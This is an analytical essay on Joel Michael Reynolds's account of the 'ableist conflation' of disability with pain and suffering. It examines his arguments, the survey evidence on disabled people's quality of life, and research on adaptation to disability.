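# Joel Michael Reynolds on the "Ableist Conflation" of Disability with Pain and Suffering

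## What is the ableist conflation, and why does it persist?

The philosopher of disability Joel Michael Reynolds introduced the term "ableist conflation" for the habit of treating disability as if it were, or always brought, pain and suffering. In *I'd rather be dead than disabled* (2017), Reynolds used the idea to explain why so many doctors still see disability as a personal tragedy. *The Life Worth Living* (2022) extended it to explain why philosophers since Plato have found it obvious that some lives are not worth living.

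Reynolds, who uses the pronoun "they", earned a doctorate at Emory University in 2017, spent a year at the Hastings Center, a bioethics institute, and has taught at Georgetown University since 2020. They founded and edit *The Journal of Philosophy of Disability*. They have written the 2022 book and some fifty articles and chapters, and have co-edited several collections, including *The Disability Bioethics Reader* (2022) and *The Art of Flourishing* (2025). *Reynolds CV* (Reynolds 2026) lists their next monograph, *The Meaning of Disability*, as expected from Oxford University Press in 2028.

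The background is a long dispute over what disability is. On the medical model, it is an individual misfortune caused by a defect of the body or mind. On the social model, it is largely a disadvantage that society imposes on people with impairments, meaning atypical bodily or mental forms or functions. If a wheelchair user cannot get into a library because of its steps, the problem is her legs on the medical model and the steps on the social model. British activists developed the social model in the 1970s. Jan Grue, a scholar and wheelchair user, recounts in Boston Review that they blamed industrial capitalism, which required interchangeable workers with interchangeable bodies. American activists of the same period borrowed from the civil rights movement and presented disabled people as a minority.

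Reynolds describes the ableist conflation as a synthesis of what disability scholars had been saying and, before them, activists in Britain's Union of the Physically Impaired Against Segregation and the American Independent Living Movement. Even a US federal agency has published a similar complaint. The National Council on Disability's position paper *Assisted Suicide* includes the charge that society has often let disabled people know it thinks them better off dead. Reynolds adds an explanation of why the medical model has survived decades of criticism. Reynolds thinks it survives because people cannot hear the word "disability" without thinking of suffering.

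The conflation is only one part of ableism, the assumption that a standard able body or mind is in itself better than a non-standard one. In Truthout's *Ableism Organizes Most Social Life. How Do We Dismantle It?*, an interview with the philosopher George Yancy, Reynolds splits ableism into a belief that a normal body exists and the conflation itself, a belief that disabled ways of living involve pain, suffering and disadvantage. Reynolds gives the example of their brother Jason, who had cerebral palsy, muscular dystrophy and hydrocephalus and needed care around the clock. Whenever the family brought him to a service at the evangelical church of Reynolds's childhood, people came up to pray for his healing because they assumed he suffered. Reynolds says Jason had one of the happiest lives of anyone they have met. His seizures were a real problem, but people often began praying before they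 had considered what he needed.

### The four claims

In the book, Reynolds breaks the habit down into four claims, lightly reworded here:

1. Disability necessarily means lacking, or being deprived of, some natural good.
2. Anyone deprived of such a good is thereby harmed.
3. Harm causes pain and suffering, or is itself a form of them.
4. So disability comes along with pain and suffering, or directly causes them.

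The premises in the 2017 list report that people conceive of disability as a lack, consider such a lack a harm, and understand harm to bring suffering. The 2022 version omits these references to what people think and adds "necessarily", so it reads as a direct argument. The conclusion changed too. In 2017, Reynolds gave a weak version, in which disability is "coextensive with" pain and suffering, and a strong version, in which disability causes them.

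In the 2022 wording, the conclusion follows only if every harm involves suffering. But "harm causes suffering" may be a rough generalisation, like "smoking causes cancer", which is true although many smokers never get cancer. In that case disability could be an exception, and the argument fails. If the premise instead means that every harm causes suffering, the argument is valid but the premise is false. For example, a thief who empties the bank account of a man who dies without ever noticing has harmed him without making him suffer.

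This matters because some of Reynolds's opponents believe that disability harms people without making them suffer. Reynolds quotes a 2000 book by the bioethicist Allen Buchanan and three co-authors, who wrote that disabilities as such diminish opportunities and welfare, even if the people who have them "do not literally suffer". Reynolds asks how they know this, and complains that the book repeatedly runs "disease and disability" together. But in the quoted passage, Buchanan and his colleagues infer harm from disability without inferring suffering from harm, so if they are wrong, their mistake is about harm.

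"Coextensive", by contrast, does not follow from the premises on any reading. Two things are coextensive when neither occurs without the other. If disability and suffering were coextensive, all suffering would go with disability. Nothing in the premises suggests this, and a toothache is a counterexample. So the version Reynolds labels weak is in one respect the stronger of the two. Presumably they meant only that people expect disability and suffering to go together. Elsewhere in the 2017 article they write "concomitant", and in the book they write "comes along with", which avoids the mistake.

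The conclusion that disability brings suffering also doesn't, on its own, explain the attitude that a disabled life is not worth living. Nearly every life has suffering in it. The attitude requires a further claim, that the suffering is bad enough to outweigh everything else, and the list doesn't include that claim.

Aristotle's account of blindness, which Reynolds discusses, illustrates the scheme. In the *Metaphysics*, Aristotle calls blindness a privation, but he counts a creature as blind only if it lacks sight at an age when it would naturally have it, so a newborn kitten is not blind. This is very close to the claim that disability is the lack of a natural good, though Aristotle is treating sight as a natural attribute and has not yet called it a good.

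Harm is harder to find in the passage. Reynolds takes Aristotle to define blindness by "a violent, harmful taking away", but Aristotle mentions violent taking away separately, as something else that people call privation, and nobody took anything from a person blind from birth. The connection to harm has to come from Aristotle's ethics. On Grue's reading in Boston Review, Aristotle thought the natural capacities of an adult man were essential to *eudaimonia*, or flourishing, so anyone sufficiently unlike such a man could not have a good life. Even this does not connect disability to pain, because flourishing for Aristotle means living and acting well, not feeling a certain way, and a person can fall short of it without being in pain.

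The same problem applies to the notorious line in the *Politics*, "let there be a law that no deformed child shall live", which Reynolds presents as a policy based on the idea of lack. Aristotle does not say there that such children suffer. Grue adds that Aristotle also thought women, whom he regarded as something like deformed men, could not flourish, yet he did not propose killing girls. So lack cannot be the whole explanation either, and Grue thinks malice would explain the law equally well.

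John Stuart Mill, another of Reynolds's examples, thought it better to be Socrates dissatisfied than a fool satisfied. Reynolds reads "fool" as a reference to intellectual disability. He may be right, but Mill's fool is satisfied, so Mill's objection to that life was not that it involved suffering. These texts are good evidence that philosophers have treated disability as a deficit, but much weaker evidence that they have mistaken it for pain.

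Reynolds does not endorse this argument, so none of this shows a fallacy in their own reasoning. They offer the argument as a reconstruction of a "habit of ableist thinking" and claim only that "something like" these ideas lies behind people's intuitions. They reject the conclusion outright, along with the premise that disability is always a lack, citing Deaf people who regard deafness as membership of a signing culture and not as a loss of hearing. They do not deny that some disabilities hurt. They are less definite about the other premises, noting only that philosophers disagree over what counts as a harm. It is therefore somewhat unclear how much of the habit they consider an error, since a reader could accept everything Reynolds says about deafness and still think that losing a natural good is a harm.

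### Why the habit lasts

The conflation persists partly because nobody defines "disability", "harm", "pain" or "suffering" precisely, so its claims pass for common sense. Reynolds points out that it is unclear whether needing glasses counts as a disability. In the book, they add that philosophers have ignored or discounted what disabled people say about their own lives. But vagueness and neglect would protect almost any prejudice, so these factors don't explain why this one persists. Reynolds's 2017 explanation is a theory of pain as a sign.

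Reynolds draws on the philosophers Charles Sanders Peirce and Martin Heidegger. Peirce, a founder of semiotics, the study of signs, held that a sign always involves three things: the sign itself, the object it stands for, and the "interpretant", a further sign that it produces in somebody's mind. For example, smoke stands for fire and produces the thought of danger, which can then serve as a sign of something else. Reynolds takes from Heidegger the idea that a sign works only within a whole world of familiar connections, and that its purpose is to orient us, as a signpost does.

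Pain makes a person attend to their body. When it is unwelcome and beyond their control, they see themselves as an object that things happen to. It reminds them that they are exposed to the world, and that this exposure ends in death. Reynolds calls pain "the ultimate sign of mortality". People who fear disability imagine it as an unwelcome bodily change that they cannot control either. Once they conflate it with pain, disability takes on pain's meaning, and they react to it as they would to a threat to their lives.

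Reynolds's account explains one familiar reaction rather well. A two-handed person who meets somebody born with one hand is apt to imagine *losing* a hand, which would be painful and frightening. The person born with one hand never went through that loss. On this account, the fear comes from the imagined change, not from the life the other person leads.

As an account of where the conflation comes from, though, the theory of signs is close to circular. On this theory, disability inherits the meaning of pain once people have conflated the two, but the conflation is what needed explaining. Before that, they are connected only because both involve unwelcome changes to which the body draws attention. Ageing involves such changes too, yet people do not usually say they would rather die than grow older. The theory also fits poorly with the slogan in the article's title. If disability frightens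 people because it reminds them of death, choosing death is a strange way to escape that fear. The article's epigraph, a line from Aeschylus, suggests a simpler motive: it is better to die once than to suffer every day. Someone who thinks like that expects a lifetime of misery, and that expectation explains the slogan without the theory of signs.

By 2022 Reynolds had shifted emphasis, tracing the error in the book to an idea of ability as personal control. That idea might lead to the conflation because, if being able means being in command of one's own body and affairs, pain and disability both look like losing command, and people who dread that loss may not bother to tell them apart. This explanation seems to merit more attention than the theory of signs, partly because it better fits the one piece of survey evidence Reynolds cites.

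### The 2008 poll

Reynolds heard an uncle say "I'd rather be dead than disabled" in front of several disabled relatives, to explain why he rode a motorcycle without a helmet. To show that the thought is common, Reynolds cites a news report of a 2008 American poll. Kelton Research surveyed 1,000 adults online between 12 and 16 June for Disaboom, an online community for disabled people. Media Dis-n-Dat's *Disaboom survey says more people would rather be dead than disabled* (2008) reproduces the press release, which reports that 52 percent chose death over severe disability.

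With a stated margin of error of 3.1 points, that may or may not be a majority, but it is a startling number either way. Respondents had to choose between death and a severe disability that "forever alters your ability to live an independent life", and about half chose death. The question mentioned a loss of independence but not pain.

The share who chose death was also higher among people with more education and income. It was 57 percent among people with a college education, compared with 30 percent among those who had not finished high school. In households with incomes of $75,000 or more it was 59 percent, compared with 45 percent in those with $25,000 or less. It is hard to see why the expectation of pain would rise with income and schooling, but a fear of losing control might, if richer and better educated people are more used to having control. This is a guess, since the release gives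 no reasons for anyone's answer. Whitney Sivill, a Disaboom blogger, guessed that able-bodied people choose death because they have "no point of reference" (Disaboom, 2008).

To show that the conflation causes such answers, researchers would have to find out what respondents had in mind. They could ask respondents how much pain they expected and check whether those who expected the most were the most likely to choose death. Better still, they could run an experiment in which they describe the same paralysis to two randomly chosen groups and tell only one group that people who have it are in no more pain than anyone else. If both groups preferred death at about the same rate, expected pain was not the reason for the preference.

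There are rival causes to rule out. In Boston Review, Grue mentions simple dislike, contempt for people who cannot sell their labour, and Plato's wish to hide "deformed" infants for the good of the ideal state. People also sometimes prefer death for another person without imagining that the person is in pain. During the dispute over Terri Schiavo, a Florida woman with severe brain damage, 63 percent of respondents to an ABC News poll reported by Gallup favoured removing her feeding tube, in answer to a question that described her as having no consciousness. The case is extreme, and some respondents may have thought of her as effectively dead, but they can hardly have been trying to spare her pain.

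A defender of Reynolds could reply that suffering is wider than pain, and that dependence is itself a kind of suffering. In *Understanding the Meaning of a Good Death for People Living With Parkinson's*, one patient describes being stuck in bed, unable to move or do anything, as "a huge amount of suffering", and does not mention pain. But if suffering includes dependence, the thesis becomes very hard to test. A survey finding that people dread dependence a great deal and pain hardly at all would support Reynolds just as well as the opposite result. Reynolds asks readers to take the phrase "pain and suffering" with "a grain of analytic salt", because separating the two would need an essay of its own, but any test of the causal claim would have to separate them first.

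## How are disability and pain related?

*The Life Worth Living* partly separates disability from pain, a task the 2017 article left for later. It uses phenomenology, the study of experience from the first-person point of view. Reynolds describes life in chronic pain and life with a disability separately, then compares the two. If the descriptions differ, it is a mistake to treat disability as a kind of suffering, at least for the disabilities described.

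### Pain as a command

In the book's introduction, Reynolds discusses religious, neurobiological, humanist, existential and biomedical theories of pain, and complains that most theories treat it as a discrete quality or feeling. Reynolds instead compares pain to gravity. People can measure and exploit a force without really knowing how it works, and they know it mainly by its effects on them. On this account, pain commands a person to reorient themselves, as when someone who sprains an ankle stops putting weight on it. The philosopher Colin Klein, whose work Reynolds discusses, holds a narrower version of this idea, in which a pain is an order to protect some part of the body. For Reynolds, the command concerns a person's relationship to their whole life. A believer who takes pain as a punishment, for example, has a reason to repent.

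Pain prompts people to act, and resting a sprained ankle helps. But in complex regional pain syndrome, the book's example of chronic pain, severe pain, usually in a limb, outlasts the injury that triggered it, and there may be nothing the person can do to stop it. This is presumably why Reynolds calls such pain disorienting, although they think the role of pain is to orient. In Boston Review, Grue writes that acute pain is adaptive because people learn from it to avoid fire, whereas they learn nothing useful from chronic pain.

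Dzbinski (2024), in *Review of The Life Worth Living*, reports that the chapter on chronic pain draws on what Reynolds's mother told them about living with the syndrome. Reynolds finds four features in chronic pain: foreboding, beholdenness, bioreckoning and disruption. For example, a woman with the syndrome in her hand might be invited to dinner. Foreboding is presumably the dread of pain to come, so she worries all day about a flare-up. Beholdenness seems to mean being at the mercy of something, so whether she goes depends on her hand rather than her own choice. Bioreckoning is harder to interpret. Dzbinski connects it with medical and social intervention in a person's life, so it may include her deciding whether to take a drug that will make her too drowsy to talk. Disruption is the plainest of the four, and here it means that pain makes her leave before dessert. Reynolds adds that these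 features can make one another worse or milder, as when a ruined dinner gives her more to dread next time.

Reynolds also grades pain by how much of a life it takes up. Dzbinski lists "component" or "feeling" pain, "constitutive" pain or "integral suffering", and "consuming" pain or "extreme suffering". Going by the names, component pain is one part of an experience, like a toothache on a good holiday, constitutive pain shapes a person's whole life, and consuming pain leaves room for little else.

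These grades specify how bad the suffering is supposed to be, which the four claims left out. On this fuller account, people wrongly associate disability with constitutive or consuming pain, which Reynolds thinks is antithetical to anyone's well-being.

### Multiple sclerosis

Reynolds argues that disability does not automatically compel a person as pain does. A man deaf from birth who signs with his family, for example, is not compelled by his deafness in this way. Reynolds defines the meaning of disability by the experience of being "nonnormate", or outside the "normate", the scholar Rosemarie Garland-Thomson's word for the kind of human being that a society takes as its standard and ideal.

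Deafness is an easy case, but Reynolds also chose a harder one, multiple sclerosis (MS), an incurable and progressively disabling disease of the central nervous system. They rely heavily on the philosopher S. Kay Toombs, who has lived with MS since she was 30. In *Reflections on bodily change*, Toombs recounts that over 28 years the disease affected, at one time or another, her sight, hearing and balance, her control of her bladder and bowels, and her ability to walk, stand and sit up.

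Reynolds finds that MS reconfigures a person's attention, social life and existence. In the Prindle Institute's *The Life Worth Living with Joel Reynolds*, Reynolds illustrates the change in attention with an example from Toombs. For someone with tremors, a bowl of soup becomes a problem to solve rather than something to eat from. Toombs experienced the social change at the airport, where people treated her as non-existent because she was in a wheelchair and her husband was with her. The existential change seems to be the broadest, affecting what a person can hope for and who they take themselves to be. Reynolds writes that new goods and new senses of self arise as others fall away.

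They conclude that even in the case of MS, the link between disability and constitutive or consuming pain "proves false". Pain is a common symptom of MS, but they argue that a life with MS need not be organised around it.

Toombs's own descriptions are darker than this summary suggests. *The body in multiple sclerosis* (Toombs, 1992) describes the malfunctioning body as alien to the person and as an "oppositional force" that thwarts her plans. *The lived experience of disability* (Toombs, 1995) concerns "profound disruptions of space and time", and disruption was one of the four features of chronic pain. If pain is a command to reorient oneself, then a body that intrudes on a person's attention and makes her change her plans does much of what pain does. Reynolds can reply that disability does not issue such commands *automatically*, as the deaf man shows. That is true, but then the contrast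 between pain and disability holds for deafness and is blurred for MS, which was supposed to be the harder test.

Toombs's testimony does support a narrower conclusion. Much of what she describes is not pain, and a doctor who heard "MS" and thought only of painkillers would miss the problems she describes with the soup and at the airport. Still, someone could accept this and think MS is bad to have because it thwarts plans.

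Reynolds studies one disease, and told the Prindle Institute that they deliberately did not offer a phenomenology of disability in general, because the method starts from particular experiences and generalises only as far as it can. One counterexample is enough to refute the claim that disability *necessarily* brings consuming pain, and MS is a better one than deafness because it is not a mild condition. But one counterexample does not refute the claim that disability *usually* brings such pain. Toombs cannot speak for everyone with MS either, since the disease's course varies greatly and few patients have her training in describing experience.

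Dzbinski quotes the book as calling the three features "general structures of the lived experience of disability", which seems too broad. A person can reconfigure only what was already configured, and someone born with one hand never had to adjust to losing the other. Reynolds may have seen the problem, since Dzbinski gives the term as "(re)configuration". But the testimony of a woman who fell ill at 30 is not enough to show that these structures hold for people disabled from birth.

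### Ability, access and care

Reynolds blames the conflation on the idea of ability as personal control. According to Dzbinski, this idea assumes a standard body that people can perfect, and it confuses autonomy with independence. A woman who needs an assistant to dress her but chooses her own clothes, job and friends is autonomous but not independent. People who overlook the difference will think that anyone who needs help has lost control of their life.

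In an interview with Kinross (2022), *Life is worth living in all sorts of bodies and minds*, Reynolds identified two errors in the common view of ability. People think that what someone can do is a property of that individual, and that it determines the individual's well-being whatever the context. Reynolds argues against the first that if the oxygen left the room, everyone in it would lose the ability to breathe, although their lungs had not changed. Reynolds told the Prindle Institute that abilities are therefore relationships between organisms and environments, and even that every sentence of the form "I can do X" is a philosophical mistake.

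This is too strong. Salt dissolves only in a suitable solvent, but solubility is still a property of salt, and one that sand lacks. In a room with plenty of oxygen, one person may breathe easily while another, who has cystic fibrosis, struggles because of a difference in their lungs. The oxygen example shows that abilities depend on surroundings, but it doesn't show how much of a particular inability is due to the surroundings and how much to the body. Reynolds also agreed with the interviewer that it is inaccurate to say that a wheelchair user cannot get into a building with steps, but that description is accurate. The mistake is to infer from it that the problem lies only in her.

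Reynolds needs only the weaker claim that ability depends on both a body and its surroundings, and that people forget about the surroundings when these suit them. For example, people rarely think of a staircase as an aid for people with working legs. In the book, as Dzbinski quotes it, an ability can become an inability when a person loses a "structural support assumed to be a constant".

The second error matters more to the question of which lives are worth living. If abilities determined well-being, a person who could do less would live worse. Reynolds holds that well-being depends much more on access and care. Access, as Reynolds and Landre use the term, seems to cover whatever in a person's surroundings lets them do something, from a ramp to the air. It is supplied by caring systems, which may be personal, social or political. They describe a man who at first fought against using a Rascal,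 a mobility scooter. Once he gave in, he could go a mile or more from his house whenever he wanted, for the first time in years, although his legs were no better.

Reynolds's brother Jason needed far more than a scooter. Reynolds told Kinross that the family's system at home met all of Jason's basic needs, and that he was very healthy apart from colds and seizures. Grandparents looked after him when his parents were at Reynolds's soccer games, and the family got a wheelchair van only because relatives of school friends held a fundraiser. Reynolds takes this as an argument for universal health care, since no family should have to depend on such luck. In 2024 the journal *Puncta* published a symposium on the book, with responses from Licia Carlson, Jane Dryden, Kim Q. Hall and Eva Feder Kittay. The title of Reynolds's replies, "The Lives We Make Worth Living", expresses the same view of care.

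Care is plausibly necessary for a good life, if only because no baby survives without it, but it may not be sufficient. Reynolds told Kinross that some disabilities bring "disability gain", meaning goods that exist because of the disability, such as the community around wheelchair sports. Reynolds added that juvenile Tay-Sachs disease, a fatal disorder of the nervous system, brings none. Devoted parents can comfort a child who has it, but they cannot stop the disease.

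### Disabilities that hurt

Reynolds had acknowledged such cases from the start. In the 2017 article, Reynolds asked doctors to draw at least six distinctions among disabilities:

| Distinction | Illustration |
|---|---|
| Congenital or non-congenital | Blindness from birth; blindness that begins later |
| Healthy or unhealthy | A hand missing from birth; cystic fibrosis |
| Visible or invisible | An unusually formed limb; fibromyalgia, a condition of widespread pain |
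| World-creating or not | Blindness is world-creating when a person experiences it as a complete way of living and not as a lack |
| Trauma-induced or not | Blindness after an accident; blindness from birth |
| Suffered or not | Chronic pain; deafness, for many people in Deaf culture |

How disability relates to pain depends mostly on whether the disability is healthy or unhealthy. Cystic fibrosis, an unhealthy disability, impairs the lungs and causes difficulty and pain however well society treats the person. Someone born without a right hand has a healthy disability, and has trouble mainly because people have designed tools and buildings for two hands. So for unhealthy disabilities, Reynolds accepts part of the medical model, namely that some of the trouble comes from the body.

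People can suffer from things that aren't unhealthy. Reynolds points out that people obsessed with youth can suffer from ageing, even though it is natural. Reynolds also warns against judging a condition by how hard it is to go through the change that leads to it. Going blind is hard, but puberty can be hard too, and nobody concludes from this that adulthood is a misfortune.

Reynolds later accused other disability theorists of neglecting such differences. *Disability and the problem of suffering* (Reynolds, 2020) responds to the philosopher Philip Reed, who had argued that laws allowing assisted death for people with terminal or incurable illnesses at least implicitly target disabled people. Reynolds objects that Reed generalizes from a subset of conditions to all disability. Justice could eliminate the suffering that goes with some disabilities, but others involve suffering that, in words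 Reynolds takes from the philosopher Susan Wendell, "no amount of accessibility and social justice could eliminate".

Reynolds lists the conditions that disability theory usually leaves out: juvenile Tay-Sachs disease, Lesch-Nyhan syndrome, Edwards and Patau syndromes, anencephaly (in which a baby lacks most of its brain) and other conditions fatal in childhood, and various conditions involving severe chronic pain.

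In 2022 Reynolds told Kinross that doctors had learned to think of two of these conditions, Edwards syndrome (trisomy 18) and Patau syndrome (trisomy 13), as "incompatible with life" and as involving constitutive pain, but that advances in treatment had made this untrue. Many babies with either syndrome still die in infancy. But if Reynolds is right, which pain "no amount" of justice could eliminate depends partly on medicine, and a doctor who believes a baby's condition is hopeless may never offer the treatment that would relieve it.

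Grue reports in Boston Review that Reynolds's book calls it a category error to conflate disability with consuming pain. A category error is a mistake like asking what the number seven weighs. But Reynolds counts chronic pain as a disability, and told the Prindle Institute that it may *necessarily* lower quality of life. So at least one disability is painful by its nature, and disability and pain cannot belong to wholly separate categories. One could therefore object that the ableist conflation is only an overgeneralisation.

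Elsewhere in the Prindle Institute interview, Reynolds describes the mistake more accurately, as assuming that *all* disabilities bring pain and suffering. Reynolds suggests that people lack the concepts to tell disabilities apart, a lack that cognitive linguists call hypocognition, so they think of a single case and let it stand for all the rest. Someone who thinks first of Alzheimer's disease will expect disability to mean suffering. This explanation is simpler than the theory of signs and easier to test, because researchers could ask people what they pictured.

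An overgeneralisation is worse the more exceptions it has. Kinross remarked that most disabilities do not come with constant and extreme pain, and Reynolds agreed, but neither gave a figure. "Most disabilities" could also mean either most kinds of disability or most cases of it. If nine painless conditions each affected 1,000 people and one painful condition affected 20,000, nine in ten conditions would be painless, but more than two-thirds of disabled people would be in pain. The difference could matter a good deal in practice, since back pain and arthritis are both very common.

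A useful statistic would therefore have to count people and grade their pain, because component pain does not support the conflation. It would also have to separate out people whose disability *is* chronic pain, since including them raises the figure by definition. Even a high figure would not excuse the churchgoers who prayed over Jason without finding out whether he was in pain. He did not speak, but Reynolds told Kinross that they could tell from his face and body when he was in pain, and even where.

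Wendell argues that disability studies has paid too little attention to people with chronic illness or pain, whom she calls the "unhealthy disabled". She contrasts them with the disabled person people usually imagine, who is healthy and has a permanent, predictable impairment. Reynolds agrees that most scholars in the field have avoided the problem of pain. This is probably because a movement campaigning for ramps and jobs has little reason to focus on pain that would persist even in a perfectly just society.

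The neglect harms people in pain. *The Case of Chronic Pain*, a chapter in *The Disability Bioethics Reader*, describes how others doubt their word and see their lives as "unlivable and awful". Saying that disability is not suffering does not help them and may even make things worse, because it defends other disabled people's lives on the ground that they are unlike the lives of people in pain.

This creates a difficulty for the book's central argument, that the ableist conflation produces the idea that some lives are not worth living. If consuming pain can make a life not worth living, then the idea is true of some lives, and the conflation explains only why people apply it to too many. If it cannot, then even someone who believed that every disabled person was in consuming pain would be wrong to think their lives not worth living, and the error would be about pain as much as about disability.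 Reynolds's remarks on care fit the second possibility better. Reynolds told Kinross that they want to defend the interests of people like Jason and like their mother, "who is disabled through pain". Separating disability from pain helps to defend Jason's interests, but Reynolds has to rely on the argument about care to defend their mother's.

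## Can people without a disability judge what life with it is like?

Families sometimes have to decide whether to continue life support for a patient with a disorder of consciousness, such as a coma or a vegetative state. In 2016, the philosopher L. Syd M. Johnson argued that patients or their families should make this decision, provided they understand how uncertain the diagnosis and prognosis are. Reynolds replied that year, in *The Ableism of Quality of Life Judgments in Disorders of Consciousness*, that they also need to understand disability. Families sometimes stop treatment because the patient may survive with a severe disability. If they misjudge what such a life is like, the patient may die because of their mistake, and Reynolds calls this an unjust death.

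Reynolds therefore wants everyone involved, including doctors, to learn about disabled people's lives before they decide. They also propose starting from the assumption that people would prefer living with a disability to dying, "even with comparatively intense suffering". They describe the underlying problem as epistemic injustice, the philosopher Miranda Fricker's term for wronging people as knowers. In testimonial injustice, prejudice leads listeners to give a speaker too little credit, as when a doctor assumes that a paralysed woman who says she is happy must be pretending. In hermeneutical injustice, people lack or ignore the concepts they would need to understand her.

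The research behind Reynolds's starting assumption covers people who could describe how they were doing, such as cancer survivors and chronically ill adults. It is relevant to a patient who will wake up disabled, but much less so to one who may never wake up, and Johnson had warned against reasoning from one to the other. What a patient wanted beforehand may also differ from how she would feel later. Reynolds expects education to help families respect patients' wishes. But if a patient would have chosen death over severe disability, as many respondents to the Disaboom poll did, education could give her family a reason to override her wishes.

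### What disabled people report

Albrecht and Devlieger introduced the phrase "disability paradox" in *The disability paradox* (1999), for which they interviewed 153 disabled people. Of those with moderate to serious disabilities, 54.3 percent said their quality of life was good or excellent, although most outsiders would have expected it to be poor. Interviewees explained both good and poor quality of life by the balance of body, mind and spirit and by their relationships with others. The findings show that a serious disability is compatible with a good life, but not that disability makes no difference, since nearly half rated their quality of life lower than good.

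Other surveys have found that people with a disability and people without one judge life with it very differently. According to Gill (1999), in *Facts About Disability and 'Quality of Life'*, a compilation for the campaign group Not Dead Yet, 86 percent of people with high-level quadriplegia rated their quality of life as average or better, while only 17 percent of emergency staff rated life with the condition that highly. In a 2021 survey of more than 700 practising US physicians, over 82 percent believed that people with significant disabilities have a worse quality of life than other people. Reynolds discussed this survey in a webinar covered by Catholic Health World's *Professor of philosophy and disability studies on ableism and health disparities* (2025).

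A life can get worse and still be good, though, for example if its quality falls from excellent to good. So the physicians could be right even if most disabled people are content with their lives.

At least one large dataset suggests that people without a disability are right to think some disabled people are less satisfied with their lives. In *Does Happiness Adapt?*, Oswald and Powdthavee (2007) used a British household survey that interviews the same people every year. They counted people as disabled only if they were too disabled to work, and as severely disabled if they also could not manage some daily activity such as dressing or climbing stairs. On a life satisfaction scale from 1 to 7, people who were not disabled averaged 5.28, the moderately disabled 4.69 and the severely disabled 4.05. These averages leave out disabled people with jobs, who may well be more satisfied. Even so,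 4.05 is in the middle of the scale, well above what people seem to imagine when they say they would rather be dead than disabled.

The averages do not show that disability caused the gap, because people who became disabled were already less satisfied than average. Studies that follow the same people before and after they become disabled can help, but their results differ on how far satisfaction recovers.

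Oswald and Powdthavee estimated that becoming severely disabled lowers life satisfaction by 0.600 points at first. For someone who has also been disabled for the previous three years, the loss is about 0.41, roughly a third smaller. To account for those years, they subtract a further 0.055 for past disability and add back 0.249 for the combination of past and present disability. For moderate disability, the same calculation reduces the loss by about half, from 0.407 to about 0.20.

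The psychologist Richard Lucas had used the same British and German surveys and, according to Oswald and Powdthavee, found essentially no adaptation. The Incidental Economist's *Adaptation to disability* describes his result a little more mildly, saying that people partially adapted after the first year but did not return to their earlier level of happiness, and that this held even after Lucas controlled for changes in income and employment.

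The disagreement probably has a statistical cause. Oswald and Powdthavee estimated recovery by comparing each person with themselves in other years. When they also compared different people with one another, the recovery disappeared. This may be because people who were disabled throughout the survey scored about 4.3, a full point below those who never were. That gap is about as big as the drop people report in the year they become disabled, so it looks as if nobody recovers, though some of the gap may have existed before the disability. Oswald and Powdthavee suspect that Lucas's method relied more on comparisons between people, but they could not be certain that this explains the disagreement.

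Later research on whether people adapt to disability is mixed. Pagán-Rodríguez (2011), in *Onset of disability and life satisfaction*, found that the life satisfaction of working-age German men fell after the onset of disability and then recovered with time. *Adaptation in life satisfaction and self-assessed health to disability*, a study of 9,543 people in Britain who developed a long-standing illness or disability, also found a large initial fall that lessened over the years. But Jones, Mavromaras and colleagues (2018), in *The dynamic effect of disability on work and subjective well-being*, found no sign of adaptation even after ten years among people in Australia whose disability was both chronic and severe.

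Averages also hide differences between people. *Personality prior to disability determines adaptation* (2011) reports on 307 people who became disabled during the study. After four years of disability, moderately agreeable people were 0.32 standard deviations more satisfied with their lives than moderately disagreeable ones.

People who become disabled probably regain some of the well-being they lose, but less when the disability is severe. Outsiders are therefore right that becoming disabled is usually a blow, though they would be wrong to assume that every later year will be like the first. These studies provide little evidence about people disabled from birth, who never went through such a change. The surveys also mix disability with illness, as when the British question put "long term sick or disabled" in a single category. Some of the lasting loss may therefore come from conditions that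 are painful in themselves, which Reynolds has always treated separately.

### Lowered expectations

In *Against Intuitive Horribleness* (online 2021, print 2024), Reynolds argues that the disability paradox seems paradoxical only to people who already find certain impairments horrible. He thinks that when disabled people report good lives, people with this intuition should doubt it rather than the reports.

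A common reason for doubting the reports is that disabled people may have lowered their expectations. Philosophers call preferences that people have adjusted to what they can get "adaptive preferences". The usual example is the fox who cannot reach the grapes and decides they are sour. Reynolds replies that treating a contented report as suspect from the start begs the question. If the only sign that a paraplegic man is deceiving himself is that he likes a life the listener considers horrible, the listener has simply assumed that it is horrible.

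That works against a sceptic who has no other evidence. But people can become content in different ways, and some fit the objection better than others. The Dish's *Disabled But Not Despairing* (2014) quotes the disability scholar Tom Shakespeare, who distinguishes adaptation, coping and accommodation. By adaptation he means finding another way to do something, such as wheeling to the shops instead of walking. The person still gets to the shops, so they haven't lowered their standards. Coping does involve lowering expectations, as when someone who used to want a ten-mile ramble becomes happy with half a mile. Accommodation means learning to value other things.

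The objection therefore has some force against coping, but people without disabilities cope too. A retired footballer who now enjoys a kickabout in the park has lowered his expectations, yet few people would conclude that he doesn't really enjoy it. To discount disabled people's contentment in particular, a critic would have to show that it depends on lowered expectations more than other people's does, or in a worse way. For example, a man in an institution may say he likes it there because nobody has ever offered him a flat of his own.

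Disabled people might also mean something different by the same score. Oswald and Powdthavee imagine someone who thinks, "I guess I am a happy 7, bearing in mind that I am disabled". They reply that long-term disability still lowers scores in their data, which would be odd if people had rescaled their answers. This rules out complete rescaling, but partial rescaling would look just like the partial recovery they found. They also found a recovery on the GHQ, a questionnaire about psychological distress. But respondents compare their current state with how they usually are, so a problem that has become usual may no longer affect the score.

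### Sharks and amputations

The philosopher L.A. Paul argues that people cannot assess certain experiences in advance by imagining them. An *epistemically* transformative experience, such as tasting a durian for the first time, teaches a person what something is like. A *personally* transformative experience, such as becoming a parent, also changes what she cares about. But Paul allows that people do not need to imagine being eaten by sharks to know it would be bad, "whatever it is like". Her other examples of such exceptions include being hit by a bus and having one's legs amputated without anaesthetic.

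Tim Campbell and Julia Mosquera object that these exceptions cast doubt on the rule. If people can judge a shark attack without having been through one, Paul has to explain why they cannot judge parenthood. Campbell and Mosquera imagine a spectrum of experiences running from cases like the shark attack to cases like parenthood. Drawing a precise boundary along it raises the old puzzle of how many grains make a heap, and they argue that the main theories of vagueness do not help.

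Reynolds answers that Campbell and Mosquera treat the two kinds of transformation as one, and that the shark cases concern terrible events while Paul's main cases concern whole ways of living. The phrase "without anaesthetic" makes readers think about the operation. But the operation lasts hours, and it is the following years as a wheelchair or prosthesis user that may transform the person. The horror of losing a leg is therefore not evidence that life without it is horrible. Reynolds compares childbirth, which may be agonising without making parenthood agonising.

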